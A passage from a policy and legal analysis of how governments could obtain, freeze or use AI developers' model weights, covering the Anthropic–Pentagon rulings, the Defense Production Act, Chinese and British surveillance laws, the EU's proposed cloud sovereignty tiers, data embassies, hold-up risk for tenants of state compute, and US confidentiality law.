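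The majority found that the Pentagon had not violated Anthropic's rights. The Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges interpreted parts of the story differently. Lin noted that one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question about the military operation with a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority in Washington was more willing to let the department decide how much uncertainty it could tolerate.

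The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the strongest version of the government's case. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon on appeal, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a sensible reason for an army to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify telling unrelated companies to boycott the first one.

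The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Together they mean that the Pentagon may drop a developer that insists on its own terms, but that the wider campaign against Anthropic was unlawful. But on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

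#### What a tenant might learn from it

Anthropic kept its weights and its terms but lost a customer. It told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government chose not to use a statute that might have compelled the company, which could reassure other developers. But Anthropic was a large company with other customers and a strong legal team, and a start-up with six months of cash would probably have agreed to the government's terms.

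Rozenshtein made a similar point before the deadline passed, arguing that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Their decisions are weak evidence of fear, because the companies may have had no objection to the terms. Still, court records cover only the threats that somebody resisted.

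The response of other agencies matters more to a prospective tenant than the Pentagon's. Several stopped using Claude within hours of the president's post, without making their own assessment. At the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's models. A start-up that was training a model at one of the department's laboratories and using Claude to write its code could have been locked out because of a dispute between the Pentagon and another company.

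### Early access and the June directive

An executive order of 2 June 2026 also provides for government access to frontier models before their public release, and promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. The government has not published the framework that followed in August, so smaller developers cannot check how those promises would work.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the president's own officials. It cannot by itself impose a duty on a private company; that requires a statute such as the Defense Production Act. An order's promises to developers are also weak, because executive orders usually include a clause denying that they create rights anybody can enforce in court, and a president can revoke one at any time, as happened to the Biden order on AI reporting. A developer would be much safer with a signed contract that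 set out the same protections and a remedy for breaking them.

"Access" could also mean anything from querying a model to receiving a copy of it. Officials who send questions to a model on the developer's machines learn what it can do but cannot keep it, while those who receive a copy can go on using it after the test. Early access can happen by agreement, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company and later gave government partners access, all while it was suing the Pentagon.

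Another government directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. It is unclear which law, if any, the directive rested on, and this affects whether Anthropic was legally bound to comply. Under export-control rules, for example, the Commerce Department can write to a company to say that a particular product now needs a licence, and there are heavy penalties for ignoring the letter. A directive with no statute behind it is only a request, although a company that sells to the government or depends on its goodwill may feel unable to refuse. In either case, the government can stop a developer from using its model without obtaining the weights, so a tenant faces this risk in addition to theft.

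### Chinese and British powers

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is worded much more broadly than the American statutes. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. With approval and proper identification, their officers may enter restricted premises, read or take relevant files, and use a company's communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not mention AI, but a request for weights would easily fit its wording, and a request for engineers to adapt a model might too. The law requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights and allows complaints about officers who exceed their powers,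 but it provides no procedure for asking a court to cancel a request before complying. The phrase "in accordance with the law" may limit the duty on paper, but a company would take a large risk by relying on it.

Britain's technical capability notices are narrower. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can require a telecommunications operator to build and maintain the means of carrying out surveillance warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. Officials need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain any data. The minister must consult the operator, consider the cost and technical difficulty, and obtain a judicial commissioner's approval. The operator may ask for a review but may not reveal the notice without permission. A notice can also bind companies outside the United Kingdom. The term "telecommunications operator" covers cloud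 companies and perhaps a firm offering a chatbot. A start-up that only trains models would probably fall outside it, though its cloud provider could still receive a notice. If the start-up had encrypted its checkpoints with its own keys, the provider would have no encryption of its own to remove. A notice cannot make a developer retrain a model or change its terms.

### What hosting adds to these powers

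Most of these powers depend on where a company is and who it answers to, and hardly at all on whose computers it uses. An American start-up is subject to the Defense Production Act whether it trains on its own computers, on a commercial cloud or at a national laboratory. State hosting increases such a firm's exposure because the host controls the machines and can get results faster and more quietly, not because it gains any new legal power.

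How quickly officials can obtain a model matters because courts take time to act. A company that receives an order under the Defense Production Act at its own premises would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant within days. Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling in California, but it kept control of its models throughout. If officials run the machines and can copy unencrypted weights within an hour, a court order the next morning would come too late to prevent it. Encryption with the tenant's own keys helps because officials then need the tenant's cooperation, so the tenant learns of the request.

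A developer cannot contest an order it doesn't know about. If it runs its models in its own data centre, it normally learns of a demand when officials deliver it. A commercial cloud company can sometimes warn its customer, but a state host's employees may be ordered not to tell the developer.

The host's control over the machines may be the most important difference for a small firm. Suppose a start-up has spent $1.44 million on the first 20 days of a 30-day training run, using 1,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour. The host then asks it to accept broader terms of use and mentions that other projects are waiting for the machines. The host does not need the Defense Production Act to do this, because public facilities decide who gets computing time and can usually withdraw it.

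The security of an SL5 facility would make the start-up's position worse. The cap on outgoing data that stops a thief from extracting the weights also applies to the weights' owner. If the cap were one gigabyte a day, a tenant would need 140 days to send out a 140-gigabyte model. It could get the model out sooner only if the host agreed to release the file by another route. Under the Department of Energy's existing full-cost contract, the government gains unlimited rights in technical data that a tenant leaves behind when the contract ends. A host could therefore evict a tenant, delay the release of its model and then claim the right to use it, without having to compel anyone to hand it over.

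No host has forced an AI developer to hand over or change a model this way, and officials who tried would soon lose their tenants. A contract could easily reduce the risk by guaranteeing computing time until the end of a run, giving a departing tenant an encrypted copy of its files within a fixed number of days, and dropping the clause on data left behind. A start-up should ask for these terms before anything more elaborate, because they address the host's strongest bargaining position and require little of the host.

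A developer using a commercial cloud would still face some of this pressure. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic would have worked through private companies if the courts had allowed it, and the allocation power could in theory let the president reassign space in a private data centre. But in either case the government would have to give a public order that the cloud company or its customer could challenge, whereas in its own facility it could cancel a booking.

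Using a state-hosted facility increases a foreign firm's exposure more than a domestic firm's. Many of these powers are hard to use against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country. Once the company moves its weights there, officials can copy them, freeze them or refuse to release them.

| Power | Firm's own data centre | Commercial cloud | Facility run by the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
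| US Defense Production Act | Government must order the firm, which can go to court | Government could also order the cloud company, which has a defence against damages if it complies | Host may already have the files, and can reassign machines without an order |
| US supply-chain exclusion | Firm loses government business but keeps its computers | A wider ban could reach cloud companies that serve the military; a court struck one down in August 2026 | The government that excludes the firm can also end its tenancy |
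| US early access to frontier models | Firm can limit testers to asking the model questions | Firm can do the same | Host's right to inspect files could turn a test into access to the weights |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Officers can demand help and take files on the premises | Officers can approach the cloud company, which must keep the request secret | Officers may need only the host's cooperation |
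| British technical capability notice | Applies only if the firm counts as a telecommunications operator | Cloud company may have to remove its own encryption, but a warrant or other authorisation is still needed for data | Notice adds little, because the state already controls the system; tenant-held keys still help |

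## Does a sovereign cloud end state access or change which state has it?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed so that foreign governments have no legal or practical power over it. European demand for such services comes largely from fears that the US government will use the CLOUD Act to read Europeans' data and that it will order American companies to cut off European customers. A start-up worried about access by any government could easily expect more protection than a sovereign cloud provides.

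### Four meanings of sovereignty

Companies that call a cloud service sovereign may be promising any of these things:

- The data stay in a particular country or region.
- Local people run the service.
- A local company owns the provider.
- No foreign law can command the provider.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, keeps only some of these promises. Its data stay in the European Union, and staff who live there run it through German companies that Amazon set up for the purpose. But an American court could still order those companies' American parent to produce a customer's files under the CLOUD Act. Amazon says it has designed its machines so that its own staff cannot read customers' work, a technical protection whose value does not depend on the owner's nationality.

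The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill now before the EU's legislators, makes a similar point about the special versions of their services that cloud companies have launched for European customers. According to its preamble, foreign law still reaches these versions, and somebody abroad could still disrupt them.

European ownership doesn't always protect data from foreign law either. In 2024 Canadian police ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over subscriber data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario judge ruled in September 2025 that the French parent had to comply, although French authorities had warned that disclosure outside treaty channels would break French law. OVHcloud contested the order.

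### The EU's proposed tiers

The Commission presented its bill on 3 June 2026. It reports that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to stop outsiders from holding a "kill switch" over essential services.

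The bill would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, of which these matter most for state access:

| Level | Location and staff | Foreign-controlled providers | Protection against foreign law | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and equipment in the EU | Allowed | No law in the owner's country may oblige the provider to report unexploited software flaws to that country's authorities | The provider itself |
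| 2 | Data, equipment and staff in the EU | Allowed | Provider must also prevent foreign access to customer data, foreign disruption of the service and the enforcement of most foreign sanctions | Independent auditor |
| 3 | As level 2, and staff must be EU citizens | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Providers from approved countries must take the same measures as at level 2 | Independent auditor |
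| 4 | As level 3 | Barred without exception | No foreign country or company may control how the service's software develops | Independent auditor, plus a stricter security certificate |

The level 1 rule on software flaws exists because a government that learns of a flaw before anyone has fixed it can use the flaw to break in. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws quickly to the state.

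Foreign-controlled companies can qualify for levels 1 and 2, so Tech Times's claim that no American provider could legally meet the framework's standards is too broad. At level 2, an American-owned company would have to convince an auditor that it prevents access by a government that can order it to give access. Its best argument would probably be that customers hold their own encryption keys.

The Commission could open level 3 to providers from a country that meets several conditions. For example, the EU must have recognised the country's data protection as adequate, and the country must have no power to make its companies interrupt a service. The United States would struggle to qualify while it claims the right to demand data held abroad and to make American companies enforce its sanctions.

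These rules apply to public bodies that buy cloud services for their own exclusive use. Nearly all of them would have to use at least level 1, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). EU countries would use risk assessments to decide which public activities, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence, needed level 2, 3 or 4. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if nothing suitable existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

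A start-up would not have to use any of the four levels, and the levels would not formally protect it. The annexes define a customer as a public-sector body, so the rules on customer data do not cover a private tenant's weights. The purchasing rules also would not naturally apply to a government that built a computing facility to rent to start-ups, because it would not be buying the service for its own use. The start-up might still benefit indirectly if a provider ran one certified system for all its customers. The Commission expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements.

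Level 4 would also create a practical problem for AI developers. The annexes exempt hardware, including American accelerators, but not software, and NVIDIA's accelerators need drivers that NVIDIA develops. Read literally, level 4 therefore seems to exclude the chips on which most developers train large models. ICLE, an American research centre that favours lighter regulation, argues that full insulation from the outside world isn't realistically available for the most important cloud and AI services. That seems right, at least for training large models.

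#### Where the bill stands

The bill needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*). Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, aimed only to produce a progress report by then, according to Karniyevich and Fazlioglu's *The EU's proposed CADA*. On 18 November, European Parliament Research's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal.

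The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's analysis, gave a negative second opinion on *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* but let the responsible department proceed. The proposed rules would apply a year after the law entered into force, and public bodies that had to change provider would then have up to 12 months to do so. Even if the Parliament and the Council agreed by mid-2027, some moves would not finish until 2029.

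#### Two existing schemes

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, already awards a sovereignty certificate called SecNumCloud. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the bill as an attempt to scale up ideas that France has tested. Since 2022, the certificate has required providers to have their head office in the EU and has limited shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% in total. A certified provider can still use American technology. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives the example of S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that works with Google, and describes such joint ventures as the realistic way for American providers to reach the bill's higher levels.

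The European Commission also wrote a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchasing. It grades services under eight headings, whereas SecNumCloud is a certificate that a service either has or lacks. At the bottom grade, SEAL-0, companies outside the EU control the service under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but has limited practical force. Because one heading is environmental sustainability, a good overall score might partly reflect low energy use. A tenant concerned about state access would therefore need the separate grade for legal jurisdiction.

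### What American companies object to

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained the day the bill appeared that it excludes trusted companies because of where they are headquartered (*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, CCIA Europe, 2026). In October the association published a widely quoted estimate that the bill would cost Europe €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's highest figure.

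CCIA Europe commissioned the study, which the Brussels think tank ECIPE published. It totals what governments and companies would spend on switching providers and rewriting their software, with rewriting making up 69%. According to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe That Data Sovereignty Requirements Could Cost* (2026), about €80 billion comes from a scenario in which the EU extends the rules to a quarter of cloud work in essential private industries. The bill would not itself extend them, but it would let the Commission impose risk assessments and protective measures on private companies in critical sectors through later legislation, after consulting national governments.

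Without that scenario, the estimate falls to about €35 billion, roughly twice the Commission's upper figure. This is still a serious disagreement, but much smaller than a factor of six. The estimate also supports the Commission's worry about dependence on current providers, if customers would have to spend so much on rewriting software to leave them.

CCIA Europe wants the EU to drop the tests of corporate origin and staff nationality, rely on technical safeguards, and apply sovereignty rules only to sensitive work. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, likewise calls ownership and jurisdiction blunt tools. The companies have an obvious interest in this argument. *The Register*, as quoted by Slashdot, pointed out that they sell their own sovereign services while warning governments against demanding too much sovereignty.

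Some Europeans think the bill is too weak. In its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Eurosmart, an association of digital-security companies, asks the EU to close level 3 to all foreign-controlled providers. It argues that levels that mix foreign-controlled and other providers would undermine confidence in the whole scheme. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso, Irion (2026) expects the bill to preserve the status quo, partly because only activities that help to maintain public order would need more than level 1. According to ICLE, the Commission expects only about 10% of public-sector uses to need the top levels.

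CCIA Europe's proposal has an advantage for a tenant that fears access by any state. An encryption key that only the tenant holds helps keep out both American and European officials, while an ownership rule keeps out only the Americans. Someone with physical access to the machines may still defeat technical safeguards, but ownership rules don't prevent that either when the tenant fears the host's own government.

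### The home state keeps its powers

None of the bill's criteria limits access by an EU member state. This is deliberate, because the bill's purpose is to keep data and infrastructure under EU and national jurisdiction. National authorities would also gain a new power to inspect cloud companies' premises and copy information in any form. They could use it only to investigate suspected breaches of the Act, and its use could be challenged in court. According to the preamble, the criteria do not affect existing duties to cooperate across borders.

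#### Orders from another member state

One of those duties comes from the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one country send an order for data directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. Like the CLOUD Act, it applies wherever the data are stored. The regulation defines content as any digital data other than subscriber and traffic data, so it avoids the doubt about model weights that exists under the American statute.

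Suppose prosecutors in Munich suspect the founder of a Paris start-up of stealing training code from a former employer in Germany. The start-up rents accelerators from a French-owned provider with a SecNumCloud certificate and no business in the United States, so American prosecutors have no obvious way to compel the provider. The German prosecutors can compel it, but they need a judge's approval to demand content, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, which is the ordinary maximum for trade-secret theft in Germany. Investigators are supposed to approach a business customer before its cloud provider, unless doing so might harm the investigation. The prosecutors could easily argue that it would here, because the founder is the suspect.

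The provider would normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Because the founder lives in France, the Germans would also have to notify a French authority, which could block the order on limited grounds such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The regulation does not require providers to decrypt data, so the start-up's own keys would protect its stored checkpoints here too.

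#### A French intelligence law

A French law of July 2015 lets intelligence agencies use surveillance to defend and promote the country's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests", among other purposes. A promising AI model could plausibly count as such an interest. The agencies can demand connection records from hosting companies and, if no other lawful method would work, secretly enter a computer system and copy what it stores. Companies that supply encryption services must hand over the means of decryption within 72 hours unless they can show that they are unable to, so a tenant is again safer holding its own keys.

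The prime minister authorises each operation after hearing from an independent commission. If the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, France's highest administrative court must rule within 24 hours, and the agencies must wait for the ruling except in urgent cases. In this respect French law is stricter than section 702, although it openly allows surveillance for economic purposes. It doesn't expressly authorise agencies to pass a start-up's weights to a rival, and French officials would have little reason to damage a French developer, though they might see a foreign competitor's model differently.

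For a French start-up, the choices look roughly like this:

| Where it keeps its weights | American authorities | French authorities | Judges in most other EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt | Can order the company to produce the files | Can order the start-up, or send the company an e-Evidence order | Can send the company an e-Evidence order |
| French-owned sovereign cloud | Need a treaty request or covert access, unless the provider does enough business in the United States | Can order the provider or use intelligence powers | Can send the provider an e-Evidence order |
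| Facility run by the French state | Need a treaty request or covert access | Already run the machines | Can ask France for help; an e-Evidence order may work if the facility counts as a service provider |

If a start-up moved from the American company to the French-owned one, the American government could no longer compel its host, and the start-up would be little more exposed to France, which could already send it orders. The move could be worthwhile because the start-up can challenge French officials in its own courts and its founders can vote in French elections, neither of which helps them much against the American government. If the start-up then moved into a facility run by the French state, it would gain no further protection against American orders and would give French officials operator access.

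An American-owned developer would benefit much less from a European sovereign cloud. American courts could order the developer itself to produce its files, no matter who owned the machines, and storing its weights there would also make them easier for a European government to access.

### Data embassies

A host country could go further and agree that another country's law governs the data on its soil. Luxembourg agreed to this in a 2017 treaty with Estonia. Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government, so that its administration could keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its computers at home. People call this a data embassy, but the 1961 convention that protects ordinary embassies does not clearly cover a room of rented servers with no diplomats in it. The two governments therefore wrote comparable protections into their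 treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room without Estonia's consent, and they may not search or seize what it contains.

Estonia uses the room for its own data, so the owner of the files is also the state whose law protects them. Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the idea to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until the middle of May. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

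- In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data and systems under its own law, much as Estonia does.
- In an extended hub, a private operator would serve customers under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia would serve customers whose content was subject to the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had approved.

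Developers cannot rely on these promises while the law is still a draft, and even if it passes, most of it would have no effect without agreements with particular countries.

A company would also still be subject to a government. In a virtual hub governed by American law, American courts could issue orders about a customer's content, and the Saudi authorities would be expected to help enforce them. An American developer might welcome that, because it already knows American law. For a European developer trying to avoid the American government, the governing law would matter more than where the building is.

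Treaties of this kind bind governments to each other. If Luxembourg broke its promise, Estonia could protest as a fellow EU member, and Luxembourg would damage a data-centre business that depends on foreign customers' trust. A start-up in a Saudi hub would probably need its own government to take up the complaint, and that government might care more about oil prices or a defence agreement. Saudi Arabia would have a commercial reason to keep its promise, since one seizure could drive away every other tenant, but this reason would be weakest when a tenant's model was worth more to the state than the hub's remaining business.

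A developer could improve its position by insisting on the right to bring a claim itself before a tribunal outside Saudi Arabia, and by keeping an encrypted copy of its weights in another country. Neither would stop Saudi guards from letting officials into the facility. The developer could ask for guards from the country whose law governs the hub, but that country's government would then have people with physical access to the developer's machines.

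## Can a government bind itself not to look?

If Luxembourg searched the data room it hosts for Estonia, it would break a treaty with another state. A start-up that rents machines from its own government has only that government's promise of confidentiality. The government writes the promise, interprets it from day to day and can change the law that courts apply to it. The officials who sign the contract may intend to keep it, but they may leave office before the start-up's model is worth taking.

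Governments have sometimes dealt with this problem by giving up power. English kings found it hard to borrow because nobody could make them repay, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying his bankers. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders came to trust the government after the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over taxes and spending. The government paid as much as 14% interest in the early 1690s but only about 3% by the 1730s. Other historians give more credit to better tax collection. Still, a government can gain by making its promises harder to break, and a state computing facility would probably attract more developers if the state could not read their work.

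### Halfway through a training run

A tenant that gets good terms at the start may not keep them. In 1978 the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described a problem now known as hold-up. One party invests in something that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other can then demand better terms for itself, up to the amount the investor would lose by leaving. A sensible investor foresees this and invests less or stays away, unless something prevents the other party from reopening the deal.

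Take again the start-up that rents 1,000 accelerators from a state host for 30 days at $3 per accelerator-hour. If a private cloud charges $4, the run costs $2.16 million with the host or $2.88 million elsewhere. Before the run begins, the host could raise its price by up to $720,000 before the start-up would prefer the private cloud. By day 15, the host's power depends on whether the start-up can take its latest checkpoint with it. (Assume that moving costs $200,000.)

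| Choice on day 15 | Cost to finish | Most the host could demand to let the run continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the original terms | $1.08 million | – |
| Leave with the checkpoint | $1.64 million | $560,000 |
| Leave without it and start again | $3.08 million | $2 million |

The host has slightly less power over the start-up than at the beginning if the start-up can take its checkpoint, but nearly three times as much if it can't. In the second case, the host could demand more than $3 million by the last day. It could ask for access to the weights instead of money, and a start-up that put the expected cost of granting access below $2 million would have reason to agree. In a crisis, a minister might risk scaring off future tenants to get access to the current model.

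### What secrecy law leaves open

American law protects a tenant's secrets much better against competitors than against the government.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. But the Act allows any disclosure that the law authorises, and it doesn't stop an agency from using a secret itself. It may not cover the contractor employees who run most national laboratories. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on the Justice Department prosecuting the government's own officials, perhaps for following orders. A company can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release its secrets, but only if it hears of the decision in time.

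Freedom-of-information law lets anyone, including a competitor, request government records, but it exempts confidential commercial information. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* describes a 1974 test under which companies that had to supply information could normally use the exemption only by showing that release would cause certain harms, such as substantial damage to their competitive position. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on individual shops' food-stamp payments. Information is now confidential "at least where" its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a careful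 tenant would get one in writing. The login notice at Oak Ridge is close to the opposite of such an assurance, because it tells users to expect no privacy. Even with an assurance, the exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't stop other agencies from seeing the files.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, but it exempts "otherwise lawful" activity by government bodies. A start-up would therefore have to show that officials broke some other law, and the other statutes have gaps. It would also have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to some claims for wrongful acts, and in 2005 the D.C. Circuit let a drug maker pursue one after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets online.

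A contract claim is more promising. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* that the government had to pay damages. So a government can promise to pay if the law changes, even though it can't promise that the law will stay the same. Courts may still excuse the government when the breach results from a general law for the public good, and a wartime statute on AI models might qualify. The court that hears large contract claims against the United States mostly awards money and would rarely order officials to stop a breach. A tenant whose contract is with the university or company that runs a laboratory might have no contract with the United States.

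### When breaking a promise becomes a taking

The Constitution offers one more protection, because the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, decided in 1984, explains when this covers a secret. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on test data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's product, and publish results on health and safety. Monsanto sued, and the Court reasoned as follows:

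1. Trade secrets that state law protects are property, so the government may have to pay for taking them.
2. The main question is whether the agency's disclosure or use of a secret defeats an expectation on which the company reasonably relied when it invested.
3. Monsanto could have no such expectation for data it submitted after the 1978 change. It knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products.
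4. Nor could it for data submitted before 22 October 1972. The pesticide law did not then address confidentiality, the Trade Secrets Act was "not a guarantee", and the agency had made no express promise. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed. In an opinion reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, she complained that the majority had avoided the question of what companies at the time had reason to expect.
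5. Between those dates, the law itself promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. If the agency broke that promise, it would be taking Monsanto's property.
6. The taking would serve a public purpose, so Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the agency.

An AI tenant's rights would therefore depend on its contract. A tenant that accepted the Department of Energy's contract for free use, which gives the government unlimited rights in data, would be like Monsanto after 1978 and could hardly claim a taking. A tenant with an express promise of confidentiality would be like Monsanto between 1972 and 1978 and might have a claim. But the government could change the terms for later data, as Congress did in 1978. The tenant would then have to accept the new terms for each later checkpoint or move out, perhaps in the middle of a run.

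Compensation also can't make a training method secret again once competitors have learned it. A court would have to value an unreleased model from a company that may never have made a sale, and the company could run out of money before the court decided.

It is even less clear what the government would owe if it secretly copied a model and used it only for intelligence work. The tenant would still have its model, and the tenant's competitors would have learned nothing. In the Monsanto case, the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* called the company's comparisons with physical invasion of property overdrawn. Government lawyers would probably say the same about a copied checkpoint. The tenant might be able to show only that it had lost a possible sale to the government.

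### Laws that wall data off

Congress has gone further for some kinds of data and prohibited officials from using them for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) describes the rules for census and tax records. The U.S. Code's *Title 44* covers information that people and companies give to statistical agencies under a pledge of confidentiality, and its *Title 6* (2024) covers what companies voluntarily tell the government about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

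| Protected data | Permitted use | Main exceptions | Longest prison term | Can the victim claim damages under the statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census answers | Statistics only, by sworn staff | Few; courts may not use the answers as evidence without consent | Five years | No |
| Other official statistics | Statistics only | Informed consent, with the agency head's approval | Five years | No |
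| Critical-infrastructure information | Protecting infrastructure | Criminal investigations, Congress and its auditors | One year, plus loss of office | No |
| Tax records | Mainly tax administration | Many, including some criminal investigations | Five years | Yes |

The infrastructure law is the closest model for AI hosting, because it was meant to encourage companies to share secrets to improve security. Industry asked for many of its protections, according to the Congressional Research Service. A tenant's report of a weakness in the facility might qualify for protection if the tenant added the required notice. The tenant's model weights probably would not, because they contain little information about the security of infrastructure. Even for protected information, the exception for criminal investigations does not require a warrant.

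The census law has the longest record. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace it to a practical worry that companies would not answer truthfully if regulators could read their forms. In the early 1900s, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to show manufacturers' returns to a bureau investigating large corporations. The director refused, and the cabinet backed him. A 1909 law then put the protection for business data in writing. Individuals had only a presidential proclamation to protect them. Officials in the First World War decided it did not have the force of law, and used census answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

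In March 1942 Congress removed the protection by passing the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department give confidential census data to any agency that needed them for the war. The Census Bureau helped to lobby for the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943 the Secret Service requested a list of Japanese Americans in Washington. Supplying such data was legal under the Act, as Anderson and Seltzer told Fordham University. The provision expired in 1947, but the public got firm evidence of the disclosures only some 60 years later. The bureau had no record of them, and the researchers found copies of the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*.

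Companies seem to have accepted the wartime use of their data, mostly for planning and procurement. They objected more when the Justice Department sought census returns for competition cases. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the St. Regis Paper Company could not withhold the copies of census forms it kept in its files. Congress reversed the result a year later.

On this record, a statute can help officials resist their superiors, but it protects only what its wording covers, and Congress can suspend it in an emergency. A tenant with an unusually capable model should expect a war to put the same pressure on its host. Unlike a secret order, a new law gives the tenant some warning.

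### Protected data in 2025 and 2026

Two recent disputes, one over tax records and the other over Social Security records, tested the US government's promises of confidentiality. They concern individuals rather than companies, and neither involves AI, but they show how the executive branch behaved when it badly wanted data that another agency held under legal protection.

#### Tax records for immigration enforcement

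In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tax code allows some disclosures for criminal investigations, but only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a case and only if they supply the person's name and address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, sending all the results to a single ICE employee. For nine-tenths of the addresses it supplied, the IRS's system matched a name and taxpayer number without checking the address ICE had provided against its own records. Some requests had entries such as "Unknown Address" in the address field.

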